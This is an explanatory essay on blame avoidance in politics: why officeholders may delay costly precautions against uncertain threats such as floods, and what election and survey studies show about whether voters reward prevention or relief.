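# Blame avoidance and waiting for certainty: why officeholders delay action on uncertain threats

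## Two ways to be wrong about a threat

Blame avoidance is the practice of choosing what to do, or how to present it, in order to limit the blame one will receive. Political scientists use the idea to explain why politicians keep awkward subjects off the agenda, look for scapegoats and pass decisions to somebody else. A narrower use concerns uncertain threats, such as a flood, an epidemic or an attack by a hostile neighbour, where officeholders must decide whether to spend money on precautions before anyone can be sure of the danger. Proof may come only when the disaster happens. On one account, officeholders still tend to wait for it, because a costly precaution that turns out to be needless will hurt them, while voters will mostly forgive a disaster that nobody could have been sure of.

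The same dispute has reached artificial intelligence, with each side concerned mainly about one kind of mistake. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, describes calls for precautions now, on the grounds that waiting for full scientific certainty would mean losing the chance to avoid the worst outcomes. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, an American body, argues instead that speculative worries should not hold back concrete benefits.

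### One warning, four outcomes

Suppose officials warn a minister that there is a one-in-ten chance of a river flooding in the next few years and doing £20 billion of damage. A barrier would stop the flood, but it would cost £1 billion and work would have to start now. On these invented figures, building is the better bet for the country, because a one-in-ten chance of losing £20 billion is an expected loss of £2 billion, twice the price of the barrier. The minister can build or wait, and the flood may or may not come.

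| | The threat is real (1 in 10) | The threat is not real (9 in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| **The minister acts** | Successful prevention. The public sees a bill for 1 billion and no flood. | False alarm. The public sees a bill for 1 billion and no flood. |
| **The minister waits** | Missed threat. The public sees the flood and, before long, the warning that came before it. | Nothing happens. The public sees nothing, and may never hear of the warning. |

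Successful prevention can look exactly like a false alarm. A town with an expensive flood barrier stays dry whether the barrier held back a catastrophe or was never needed.

In *To Act or not to Act*, the economists Fishman and Klunover (2020) build a formal model of an incumbent who faces a possible disaster, decides whether to act, and then stands for re-election. If she does not act, voters always learn whether the threat was real, because the disaster either strikes or doesn't, but if she acts, they learn this only sometimes. Fishman and Klunover give the example of a floodgate. If the gate blocks the water completely, no one can tell afterwards whether there would have been a flood, but if a little harmless water gets past, people have evidence that the gate was needed. They also mention the controlled burning of Californian forests, where people may later complain that a policy that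 worked was too aggressive and cost too much.

Real cases are more complicated than the table's four boxes. A barrier built to half the necessary height, for example, fits none of them well. In *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, a study of foreign policy failures, Meyer (2016) separates mistakes about a threat's likelihood from mistakes about its severity, and both from responses of the wrong size or design. Timing can also be wrong, and a single episode may contain errors in both directions at different points. The table is still useful because it shows what a minister could be blamed for under each choice.

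### False alarms, missed threats and excuses

A false alarm is costly action against a threat that does not appear. A missed threat is one that does harm after officeholders were warned and did nothing or too little. Both terms describe how things turned out, not whether the decision was good. The minister who builds the barrier has a 90% chance of producing a false alarm, but on the figures given she is right to build it. Over-caution is the bad decision to act against a threat whose probability is too low to justify the cost. If the barrier had cost 5 billion, building it would have been over-cautious even if the flood then came.

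Meyer similarly distinguishes failures that people could have avoided, given the knowledge and means they had at the time, from errors that look like failures only once the costs and benefits are known. Meyer complains that scholars often acknowledge this distinction but rarely keep to it. One reason is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how much anyone could have known beforehand once the outcome is familiar. Voters presumably have this bias too.

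Hinterleitner's *Blame Games in the Political Sphere* starts from the political scientist Christopher Hood's definition of blaming as attributing something bad or wrong to some person or entity. Opponents who want to blame a minister must therefore persuade people both that there has been a loss and that the minister is responsible for it, through something she did or failed to do.

An excuse applies to the second part. In philosophy, according to *Situational dependence and blames arrow* (2024), excuses sever or at least weaken the connection between wrongdoing and responsibility. The most important excuse here is that the evidence was unclear at the time. A minister who offers it can admit that the flood was terrible and that she did not build the barrier, but dispute that a reasonable person would have built it given what she knew then.

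The blame asymmetry is the claim that an officeholder gets more blame for a false alarm than for an excusable missed threat. This could be true even though the flood does twenty times as much damage as the barrier costs, because blame depends on the officeholder's responsibility as well as the size of the loss. If the barrier turns out to be unnecessary, the loss is modest, but the minister signed for it and nobody else can be blamed. The loss from a flood is enormous, but the river caused it, and the minister's share of the blame depends on what people think she ought to have known.

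That claim compares a false alarm with an "excusable" missed threat, meaning one for which the officeholder has a decent excuse. It does not cover a minister who disregarded a specific, well-supported warning. How often officeholders have a decent excuse is a question of fact.

### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting delay can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Officeholders fear blame more than they seek credit.
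2. Prevention earns little credit.
3. Voters, rivals and the press punish false alarms.
4. The same people excuse inaction when the evidence was unclear.
5. Therefore officeholders wait for more certainty than the public interest requires.

The first premise comes from Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), which bases it on voters being more sensitive to losses than to gains. The other three describe the outcomes in the table as they affect the minister. If she builds and the flood comes, she gets little thanks (premise 2). If she builds and it doesn't come, she is blamed for wasting a billion (premise 3). If she waits and it comes, she has an excuse (premise 4), and if she waits and it doesn't, no one questions her. If the premises hold in full, waiting is the safer choice for her whether or not the threat is real.

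This holds only while the evidence is unclear. As the warnings become firmer, fewer people would accept the excuse, and eventually nobody would. A minister who thinks only of blame waits until roughly then. It would serve the country better to act once the threat is probable enough that the expected damage exceeds the price of the barrier. A later calculation can show how far apart these two points may be.

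Waiting is sometimes the right policy. Kaivanto works out when it is, using signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling a real signal from noise when both kinds of error do harm. The answer depends on the ratio of the expected loss from wrongly stopping a harmless innovation to the expected loss from wrongly letting a harmful one through. If the ratio is low enough, the regulator should stop the innovation, and if it is high enough, the regulator should let it go ahead. In between, the best policy is to wait and monitor. The width of that middle band depends on how well the available science can tell the dangerous case from the safe one. If the science can't tell them apart, the band disappears, and the regulator should avoid whichever error has the larger expected loss. So a leader who holds off because useful evidence is on its way may be doing the job properly. The complaint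 in step 5 is about leaders who keep waiting after it arrives.

Continuing to wait also has a disadvantage, because a government loses options as a threat gets closer. Meyer gives the example of a military attack, which is very hard to forecast confidently six months ahead, when a government would still have most of its options. A confident forecast is much easier a few hours before the attack, but by then the government can do little.

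### Where the argument can fail

Each of the four premises is an empirical claim and can be false. Voters might reward prevention, or might care little about a false alarm. A premise might also hold only in some countries or for some kinds of danger, which seems more likely than its being true or false in every case.

Fishman and Klunover's model leaves out the excuse, so it gives some idea of how much the argument depends on premise 4. In the model, an incumbent who does nothing always loses office if the disaster happens. One who acts loses office only if the public finds out that the threat was not real; otherwise, voters give her the benefit of the doubt. If the public always finds out, a well-informed incumbent acts only when the disaster is more likely than not, but if it never finds out, she acts on almost any threat, however remote. The minister with the one-in-ten warning would therefore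 wait in the first case, even with no excuse to protect her, and build in the second. Without premise 4, and with a public that doesn't learn about false alarms, the fear of blame produces too much action, whereas the five-step argument predicts too little.

That reversal is the serious rival to premise 4, and many people who write about security support it. In *Why Smart Cops Do Dumb Things*, the security technologist Schneier (2007) considers why the Boston authorities treated some odd devices with blinking lights, which were part of a stunt, as a terrorist matter. He argues that if a bomber left a backpack of explosives in a crowded cinema, no one would demand to know why the police had missed it. But if a device with lights and wires that looked like a film bomb turned out to be real, there would be inquiries and calls for resignations. In his view, the police overreacted because their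 jobs were at stake. Schneier's *CYA Security* explains airport rules in the same way. Before the plot to bring down aircraft with liquid explosives, no one could have blamed the screening agency for missing liquids, but afterwards the danger seemed obvious.

Others reach the same conclusion for different reasons. A Cato Institute paper on security spending describes decision-makers as afraid of "the consequences of failing to overreact". *The Costs of Having Zero-Failures Expectation of Government*, in The National Interest, gives party competition as the cause, since rivals gain from finding fault however hard the task was. Meyer concedes that very strong scrutiny can push regulators into action that protects them from blame, even where it creates new risks elsewhere. Schneier (2013) also challenges premise 2 in *It's Smart Politics to Exaggerate Terrorist Threats*, arguing that people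 respond to a strong leader, so a show of action may win support whether or not it prevented anything.

The rival argument shares premise 1 with the argument it opposes. They disagree about whether people will still accept uncertainty as an excuse after a disaster. Fear of blame favours delay if people looking back agree that the evidence was unclear, but it favours action, perhaps far too much of it, if hindsight makes the warning seem obvious. Both arguments may be right about different dangers. An official can hardly plead uncertainty about a device with wires sticking out of it, but can easily do so about a slow danger over which experts disagree.

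### Believing a warning and acting on it

Governments sometimes fail to act on a warning because they don't believe it, but there are other reasons. In a Council on Foreign Relations class on foreign policy crises, Paul Stares gives the distinction specialists usually make between failures of intelligence, where no clear warning reaches leaders, and failures of policy response. George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, take it as generally agreed that preventive action cannot succeed without early warning. Governments must also act on the warning. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* uses the term "Warning Paradox" for cases where institutions fail to turn correct intelligence into prevention, and gives the American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example.

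Whether the minister acts depends on how probable she thinks the threat is and on her action threshold, the probability above which she chooses to act. If officials put the probability at one in ten and she privately thinks it is one in a thousand, she disbelieves them, and better evidence or a more trusted adviser may change her mind. If she accepts their estimate but would act only on a threat more likely than not, she will still wait, and repeating the warning more forcefully will not change her decision.

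She can do this without being foolish or wicked. The bill for the barrier comes due this year, under her name. The flood will probably not come, so waiting will probably turn out well, and she can defend her decision if it doesn't. She may also have reasons unrelated to blame. The barrier might not work, or the money might save more lives in a hospital.

A minister who doubts a warning and one who accepts it but waits can both ask for more evidence, so outsiders find it hard to tell them apart. The minister may not be entirely sure herself. Meyer points out that people with strong feelings about an outcome tend to misread the signs of it, and lists career advancement and the blame officials anticipate among the sources of such feelings. A minister who would rather not build a flood barrier may sincerely come to think a flood is less likely than her officials told her.

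## Why officeholders fear blame more than they seek credit

According to Weaver, a minister deciding about a flood barrier could have any of three motives. She may want the policy she believes is best for the country. She may want to claim credit by getting people to see her as the cause of something they like. Or she may want to avoid blame. Earlier political scientists had written mostly about credit, notably David Mayhew, whose *Congress* (1974) described American legislators claiming it for the benefits they brought to their districts. Weaver argued that officeholders usually put avoiding blame first.

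He accepted that politicians have convictions. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, quote him as calling blame avoidance "a precondition for pursuing other policy motivations", because politicians who fail at it are likely to lose their jobs. On this view, even a minister who cares mainly about schools has good reason to be careful about flood barriers.

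Weaver expected the motive to avoid blame to be strongest when every available choice leaves some of a politician's own constituents noticeably worse off. She can claim credit for a policy that helps some people a lot and hurts nobody much. If no one stands to gain or lose much, she is free to do what she thinks is right. A flood barrier is an awkward case because the taxpayers who pay for it notice the cost, while the people it protects may never notice the benefit.

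In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, Weaver (2013) argues that blame has since become more important in US politics. Slower growth and an ageing population leave less money for new programmes, so politicians have fewer chances to claim credit. Control of Congress and the presidency changes hands often, which gives each party a reason to keep attacking the other rather than compromise before the next election.

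### Losses, gains and bad news

Weaver attributes all this to a negativity bias among voters, who give losses and bad news more weight than gains and good news of equal size. He drew partly on *Choices, Values and Frames* (1984), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had found that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, a tendency they called loss aversion. For example, many people will refuse a bet on a fair coin that would win or lose them £100.

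He also cited studies of American elections. Bloom and Price (1975) found that the president's party lost more votes in congressional elections during recessions than it gained during prosperity. Kernell (1977) argued that people who disapprove of a president are more likely to turn out and vote against his party than people who approve are to support it. Lau (1985) offered two explanations for such results: people generally expect good things of politicians, so bad information stands out, and they are more strongly motivated to avoid losses than to make gains.

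In 1986 Weaver used "negativity bias" to mean people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains. In 2013 he separated two tendencies, using "loss aversion" for the stronger reaction to losses and "negativity bias" for paying more attention to bad information than to good. The distinction matters for uncertain threats because a needless barrier and a flood are both losses, so a minister can't tell from loss aversion alone which one voters will mind more. Attention may matter more here, since a flood gets news coverage automatically, while an unneeded barrier gets it only if someone makes an issue of it.

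### The two parts of blame

In Hood's analysis, people blame someone when they perceive an avoidable loss and see that person as responsible for it. If either perception weakens, so does the blame.

Suppose an official grants a prisoner early release, and the prisoner then commits a robbery. If the full sentence would have ended before the robbery, the crime is just as bad, but the official escapes most of the blame because denying early release would not have prevented it. If an expert commission recommended the release, the official seems less responsible, even though the harm looks just as avoidable. Hinterleitner and Sager note that officials deciding on early parole for potentially dangerous criminals frequently rely on such commissions.

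The parole official faces the same problem as the minister, but with the errors reversed. Her mistake becomes public if she releases someone dangerous, but not if she refuses parole to someone who would have been harmless, because that prisoner never gets the chance to show it. An official who feared only blame would therefore keep too many people in prison, the same kind of over-caution that Schneier saw in the Boston police.

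### How voters react to good and bad results

*Negative media reporting and its effects on performance information use* (Lindermüller, Sohn and Hirsch, 2021) reviews experiments that support the idea that people give more weight to bad results than to good ones. In one, Olsen told some people that 10% of a hospital's patients were dissatisfied and others that 90% were satisfied. The two figures are equivalent, but the people told about dissatisfaction judged the hospital more harshly. James and John found a similar pattern in English local elections, where voters punished councils for extremely poor services but did not reward extremely good ones.

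*Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes* (Albrecht, Korac and colleagues, 2025) reports a German experiment in which 2,277 people read scenarios where public satisfaction with street cleaning had risen or fallen. They were then asked how responsible the mayor and the service unit that did the work were. Respondents were more willing to punish the mayor and the unit than to reward them. But they held the mayor more responsible when satisfaction rose than when it fell, which is more favorable to mayors than Weaver's argument would suggest. The stakes in street cleaning are also much lower than in a disaster, and saying in a survey that a mayor deserves a sanction has no consequences for the respondent.

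The best evidence against the premise comes from actual government decisions. Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *Risky business?*, recorded the legislative changes that made pensions or unemployment protection more or less generous in Britain from 1946 to 2014 and in Denmark from 1957 to 2014. They then compared these with the government's average support in opinion polls the following year, allowing for economic conditions and how long it had been since the last election. These are their estimates of how one such change affected government support, in percentage points:

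| | One expansion | One cutback |
|---|---|---|
| British pensions | +0.7 | −1.2 |
| British unemployment protection | +2.3 | −0.6 |
| Danish pensions | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Danish unemployment protection | −0.6 | −0.1 (could be chance) |

Only British pensions fit the expected pattern, and even there a single expansion made the effect of a cutback statistically undetectable. Lee and colleagues conclude that voters generally reward expansions about as much as they punish cutbacks. They say this suggests that negativity bias does not carry over directly into how people vote, though it doesn't disprove the bias in psychology. The effects are also modest. A British pension cutback reduced a government's support by less than the roughly 1.5 points it typically lost with each further year after an election.

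This result is a serious problem for the simple version of Weaver's theory, but it doesn't refute it. The full models use only about fifty yearly observations for each country, and Lee and colleagues count reforms rather than measuring their size, so a small cut may count as much as a generous expansion. Governments also choose which cuts to make. If ministers fear blame, they will avoid the cuts voters would punish most, and the cuts that go through will look safer than cuts in general. A more basic difficulty in applying the result to threats is that people can see a pension rise in their bank accounts. Voters who reward a pension rise may still give no credit for preventing a flood.

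Politicians could also fear blame more than they seek credit even if voters weighed good and bad news equally. Suppose a government expects 52% of the vote in a two-party contest. Losing three points would put it out of office, while gaining three would only make a likely win more comfortable. For a government expecting 48%, three more points would keep it in office and three fewer would hardly matter. So one would expect leaders who are narrowly ahead to be the most cautious, and leaders who are narrowly behind to take chances for credit.

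None of these studies observes politicians' motives directly. *On credit and blame*, a research note in the journal *Policy Sciences*, warns that analysts often invoke the two motives, although their nature is not well understood. A minister who delays a barrier because she fears a row over its cost behaves the same way as one who thinks it is a waste of money.

### Leaders with less to fear

If politicians fear blame mainly because it could lose them votes, those in safe seats should fear it little. Hinterleitner and Sager partly agree. They argue that politicians respond to the threat they perceive rather than the actual one, and that a government can carry out an unpopular policy without feeling threatened if it has wide support or if voters struggle to tell who is responsible.

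A politician whose seat is safe from the other party can still lose it to a challenger in a primary, the vote that chooses a party's candidate. Weaver pointed out in 2013 that many Republicans in the United States faced a realistic threat of this kind from the right of their own party. Such a politician has little to fear from the average voter but has to worry about a smaller group of activists with strong opinions. Whether that makes her more or less willing to pay for a precaution presumably depends on what the activists think of it.

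Leaders about to retire have no election left to lose, but they may still care about their reputation or how they will be remembered. Hinterleitner and Sager count both among the things officeholders want to protect, along with institutional power and the chance to carry out their policies. Retirement could make leaders either more or less likely to act on an uncertain threat. A minister leaving next year can build a flood barrier without worrying much about voters who resent the cost. But any flood will probably come after the minister has left, which makes it easier to do nothing.

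According to Lee and colleagues, the political scientist Paul Pierson predicted that politicians caught between popular welfare benefits and strained budgets would mostly do nothing, and hope that the economy held up until they had left office. That prediction did not come true, at least in its general form. Governments have cut benefits since the 1970s, especially for the unemployed, and many did so without an obvious electoral disaster. Fear of blame evidently did not stop them, although it may have affected which benefits they cut and how they presented the cuts.

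Weaver's theory is less able to explain why some leaders gain from being seen to confront danger. Margaret Thatcher's government was unpopular in early 1982, and Lee and colleagues attribute its recovery to the Falklands War. For *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves (2022) ran survey experiments that varied how an executive responded to a crisis. Their results suggest that taking responsibility may help a leader politically, whereas a politician concerned only with avoiding blame might be expected to deflect responsibility. If so, avoiding responsibility can be a mistake even for a leader who cares only about public approval.

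Both examples concern dangers that had already arrived. By the time Thatcher sent ships to the Falklands, Argentina had invaded, so the threat was not in doubt. A minister who spends a billion preparing for a flood that may never come has no visible enemy. She might still try to win support by describing the threat vividly, as Schneier says politicians do with terrorism, but that is easier with terrorists than with a river that looks normal. So the premise is probably weakest in an open crisis and for leaders who need to improve their standing quickly. It is more plausible for a government with a narrow lead and a warning that most voters have not heard.

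### What civil servants have to lose

Lindermüller and colleagues note that elected politicians typically worry that bad publicity could damage their image and their chances of re-election, while appointed managers worry about their autonomy and careers. An official may also face an inquiry, dismissal or, in the worst cases, prosecution.

*Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* (Donaldson, 2018) describes experiments in which the political scientists Poul Nielsen and Donald Moynihan tested whether seeing performance data changed how far elected politicians in Denmark held education officials responsible for results. Data showing poor performance made the politicians more willing to hold officials responsible, but data showing good performance did not. Left-wing politicians became less inclined to hold officials responsible for poor results after hearing that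 teachers' unions distrusted the data, but the unions' view did not affect conservatives.

Nielsen and Moynihan concluded that officials who understand this will try to avoid low scores rather than achieve high ones. But their experiments showed how politicians assign responsibility, not how officials respond. Lindermüller and colleagues came closer to testing officials' responses in a laboratory experiment with graduate students who had several years' experience in the German public sector. The students played a public manager deciding how much to spend on each of two hospitals, one of which performed worse. Those who also read press quotations criticising the performance of public hospitals were willing to spend more, particularly on the weaker hospital, and paid more attention to its figures.

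Lindermüller and colleagues interpret this as blame avoidance. The students may also have taken the criticism as a sign that the hospitals needed money, which would be a good reason to spend it. Either way, bad publicity led to more spending rather than delay. But the press was complaining about services that people already used, whereas an official who is warned about a future flood has no complaint to answer at first.

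Officials sometimes risk criminal prosecution as well as their careers. In 1992 a French court sent Michel Garretta, the former head of the national blood transfusion centre, to prison over the distribution of blood products contaminated with HIV. Three former ministers stood trial in 1999. The court acquitted two, including the former prime minister Laurent Fabius, and convicted the third without punishing him.

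In an election, voters judge everything a government has done, so one bad decision may get lost among the others. But an inquiry can go through a single decision document by document to establish who knew what on which day. An official who hears of a threat, such as a flood, therefore has a strong reason to send the minister a written warning even if she thinks the threat remote. If the flood comes, she can show that she passed the warning on. The minister, who has to find the money for any precautions, knows that her officials have this reason and may discount their warnings.

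## Do voters reward prevention?

The argument's second premise is that prevention earns little credit. The best-known evidence comes from the United States. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in each county with how the county then voted. It separated prevention (which it calls "preparedness"), or spending before a disaster to avert or reduce it, from relief, or spending afterwards to help those harmed. Relief won votes for the president's party, but prevention did not.

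### Federal money and county votes

The study covers the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties and equivalent areas. Healy and Malhotra went through federal spending records programme by programme. They counted payments to farmers for lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris as relief, and flood-control works, firefighter training and planning for hurricanes and earthquakes as prevention. They added up the spending over the three years before each election, in 2008 prices.

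| Election | Relief per person | Prevention per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

The prevention figures leave out a programme of grants to fire departments that grew after the attacks of September 2001 and focused mostly on terrorism. Including it would raise the 2004 figure to $3.55, still about a twentieth of relief spending. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis had moved to relief partly because of criticism over failures to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew. If the officials are right, blame for poor relief did affect the budget.

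To estimate the effect on votes, Healy and Malhotra fitted an equation of this form:

vote share = county effect + year effect + *a* × damage + *b* × relief + *c* × prevention + *d* × previous vote share + error

The vote share is the share won by the president's party in one county at one election. The county effect accounts for fixed features of a place, such as lying on a flood plain, and the year effect accounts for anything that affects the whole country, such as a recession. The regression therefore tests whether the party did better in a county when spending there rose by more than it did elsewhere. Spending is measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person, so an increase from $1 to $10 counts for much more than one from $101 to $110.

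In their fuller model, *b* is 0.454, so raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person goes with a gain of 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. For prevention, the estimate of *c* is −0.136, and the true value could easily be zero. A reward as large as the one for relief is very unlikely, since the top of the 95% range is only about 0.07. They also found no reward for the president's party from earlier prevention spending in counties that later suffered damage, a situation close to the minister's.

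Healy and Malhotra then tested several explanations. One was that voters fail to credit a president for projects that a successor finishes, but projects that began and ended within one term won no votes either. Larger projects did no better than small ones. The recipient of the money did matter. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but they detected no such effect for relief to whole communities, such as clearing debris.

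Only 0.4% of prevention spending went to individuals, so almost all of it was communal spending, which won no votes even as disaster relief. Voters' apparent preference for relief over prevention may therefore be as much a preference for cheques over public works. The study had too little prevention spending on individuals to show whether people would reward a president for, say, a grant to strengthen their own roof.

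The link between relief and votes is also open to some doubt. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party got more relief, about 1.8% more for each extra point of earlier support. Healy and Malhotra control for past votes, but if a White House sent aid to places where its support was already growing, some of the apparent reward would have appeared without the aid.

### Fifteen dollars saved for each dollar spent

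Voters' failure to reward prevention matters mainly if prevention works. Healy and Malhotra used the same records to estimate its value, comparing each county's damage with its prevention spending over the previous two election cycles. They controlled for past damage because a county that has just had a few exceptionally bad years will usually have better ones next, regardless of spending.

A 1% rise in prevention spending was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per election cycle, so a fall of that size is about $49.4 million. One per cent of prevention spending over the two earlier cycles was $6.7 million. That works out to $7.37 of damage avoided in a single cycle for each dollar spent.

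A levee keeps working after the first four-year cycle, but it wears out, and later savings are worth less than savings today. Healy and Malhotra assumed wear of 6% a year and interest of 4%, which together divide the saving by about 1.47 every four years. On those assumptions, a dollar spent on prevention is worth about $5.00 in the first cycle, $3.39 in the second and $2.30 in the third, and about $15 over all cycles.

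This figure is rough, and it is an average over the projects that governments chose to carry out. The statistical uncertainty in the 0.105 alone allows anything from about $3 to about $27, though even $3 would be a good return. Healy and Malhotra point out that governments probably do the most urgent projects first, so the next one would save less. On the other hand, the calculation counts only property and crops, not lives saved.

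### What people say when someone asks them

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that Healy and Malhotra looked at election results without measuring what voters wanted. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, they explained the difference between prevention and relief, warned that more spending might mean higher taxes, and asked which the government should put first. Of the respondents, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

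People often give opinions on things they have never thought about, so Gilens and colleagues looked for signs that these views were real. Before explaining the difference between prevention and relief, they asked respondents to write down what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% mentioned prevention and 33% mentioned relief. They then measured support for putting prevention first on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.80 among respondents who had read only arguments for prevention and 0.72 among those who had also read arguments for relief. One argument for relief was that officials might misspend prevention money. Gailmard and Patty have built this suspicion into a formal model, but respondents did not find the argument especially persuasive.

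Gilens and colleagues also asked about votes by having each respondent rate four imaginary governors seeking re-election. One had increased spending on prevention and one had not, and the other two differed in the same way on relief spending. The governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Increasing prevention spending still helped a governor, and it helped 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. It raised the share of people who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

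A survey company recruited respondents to fill quotas rather than sampling at random, and weighting can't correct for every difference between people who join survey panels and people who don't. Only a very unusual panel would produce a gap of 69 to 20, but the 3.3 is less certain because it is the ratio of one estimate to another, much smaller one. The wording may matter more, because respondents read that prevention is when government "spends ahead to prevent a future disaster". That implies that a disaster is coming and that the money will stop it, and nobody asked them about a barrier against a flood that never arrives.

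To check the surveys against real votes, Gilens and colleagues searched for state ballot measures that dealt only with disaster prevention. They found twelve between 1990 and 2022, including eleven referendums that legislatures had put to voters at general elections. Voters passed nine of the eleven (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. With so few cases, one more defeat would have lowered the figure to 73%, so the comparison shows at most that prevention is not unusually unpopular.

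Legislatures can also wait until voters are more likely to support prevention, such as after a disaster elsewhere. In January 2005 experts were calling the levees of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but Healy and Malhotra recount that the state took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that summer. In 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, with 64% in favour. Most voters in Los Angeles supported it, although little of the money would protect them.

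### Seeing the disaster but not the precaution

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Healy and Malhotra measured the votes of people who mostly didn't know what the government had spent on prevention in their county, while Gilens and colleagues measured the opinions of people who had just been told. Gilens and colleagues say that voters reward prevention more "at least when they are equally observable and salient", which they seldom are in real life. In the three years before the 2000 election, federal prevention spending came to $1.59 per person, which few people probably noticed. A referendum avoids this problem because the ballot itself describes the spending.

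If voters fail to reward prevention because they don't notice it, prevention they do notice should win votes. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave grants of $500,000 or $1 million to 57 communities and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. The Democrats held the White House at the time, and between 1996 and 2000 the change in their vote was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. The result fits this explanation, but Healy and Malhotra treat it as only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed from others in ways they couldn't measure.

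Voters notice relief much more easily than prevention. In August 2002, a few weeks before a national election, the river Elbe flooded large parts of eastern Germany, and the government responded with a huge aid programme. Bechtel and Hainmueller, in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, estimate that the response added 7 percentage points to the governing Social Democrats' share of the vote in the affected areas. A quarter of the gain remained at the 2005 election, and none by 2009. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Elections after the flood*, conservative voters in particular switched to the Social Democrats, and their votes probably decided the election.

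Sometimes a disaster alone seems to increase an incumbent's vote. In *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, a working paper on American mayoral elections from 1989 to 2021, Taheri Hosseinkhani (2025) finds that incumbents gained about 6 percentage points when a disaster struck in the three months before the vote. Disasters over the whole year before an election had no significant average effect. Taheri Hosseinkhani takes this as evidence that voters respond to recent events, and argues that they will not reward successful prevention because it leaves them no event to remember.

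That may be true, but the paper can't show it because it doesn't measure prevention spending. It also records disasters by state, so a mayor whose city stayed dry counts as having faced a flood if there was one anywhere in the state. Taheri Hosseinkhani reasonably says that such errors tend to make effects look smaller than they are. But they also make it hard to know whether voters were thanking mayors for their handling of the disaster or responding to something else. Turnout fell by 1.4 points on average after a disaster, and if the worst-affected and angriest people were also the least able to vote, the mayor's share of the vote would rise without anyone changing their mind.

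The effect may fade so fast because the paper studies disasters rather than aid, which people may remember for longer. Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending won about as many votes over three years as in the final year alone.

Even when voters notice a precaution, they may not reward it. In *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini find that members of Congress from districts hit by a hurricane became more likely to support environmental regulation, and that those who did tended to lose votes at later elections. The change occurred mainly among members with safe seats, which is consistent with fear of losing holding the others back. Gilens and colleagues argue that climate policy is a special case because the parties are so divided over it. That seems fair compared with levees, but any precaution could also become partisan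 once one party decides to oppose it.

### What a flood teaches people

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. People's experience of disasters did not predict how much they gave to preparation, whether it was measured by their own accounts or by records of damage and injuries in their area. More patient people gave slightly more to preparation, with the most patient third giving about two percentage points more than the least patient third.

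Support for flood control in California after Katrina probably came from attention to the danger rather than personal experience of it. Such attention doesn't last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% ranked hurricane protection first. The questions were not identical, which probably exaggerates the drop, but the wording is unlikely to explain all of it.

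The typical respondent in Bechtel and Mannino's survey gave 48% of the money to preparation. Bechtel and Mannino interpret this as limited support because it is slightly less than half. Gilens and colleagues interpret it as substantial support, which is the better reading because the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparation between 1985 and 2010. Some respondents may have split the money evenly because they had no opinion, but even that split would have been a huge change in policy.

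Bechtel and Mannino also told a randomly chosen group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That raised the average amount for preparation by about $5 million, from $44 million, which is a small effect for such dramatic information. Telling another group about the kinds of relief a government can offer made no difference, presumably because people already had relief in mind. Republicans and Democrats alike therefore seem to support prevention a little less because they don't know how well it works.

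Another of their questions resembles the minister's problem. A local government proposes a dam that would reduce flood damage by about $20 million, and some people object that the river floods only once every ten years. Most respondents leaned towards building it, although more than 30% were opposed or indifferent. Bechtel and Mannino varied the cost at random, and cutting it from $14 million to $2 million raised average support only from about 63 to about 68 on a scale from 10 to 100. The minister's voters may care more about the price, because the respondents weren't going to pay for the dam and no opposition party was telling them that it was a waste of money.

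### Legislators who misread their voters

Officeholders act on what they believe voters want, and those beliefs may be wrong. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in prevention and relief, but legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief. When told what their state was spending, along with the national average and the cost of past disasters, members of the public on average wanted about six times as much spent on both.

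*Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, adds that legislators respond to what they think voters want but remain more willing to spend on relief. Gilens and colleagues also report from the study that legislators give more weight to public support for relief than to public support for prevention. Correcting legislators' beliefs about public opinion might therefore not be enough. People who need relief know exactly what they need and will ask for it loudly, and a politician may reasonably expect to hear from them more than from people whose houses didn't flood.

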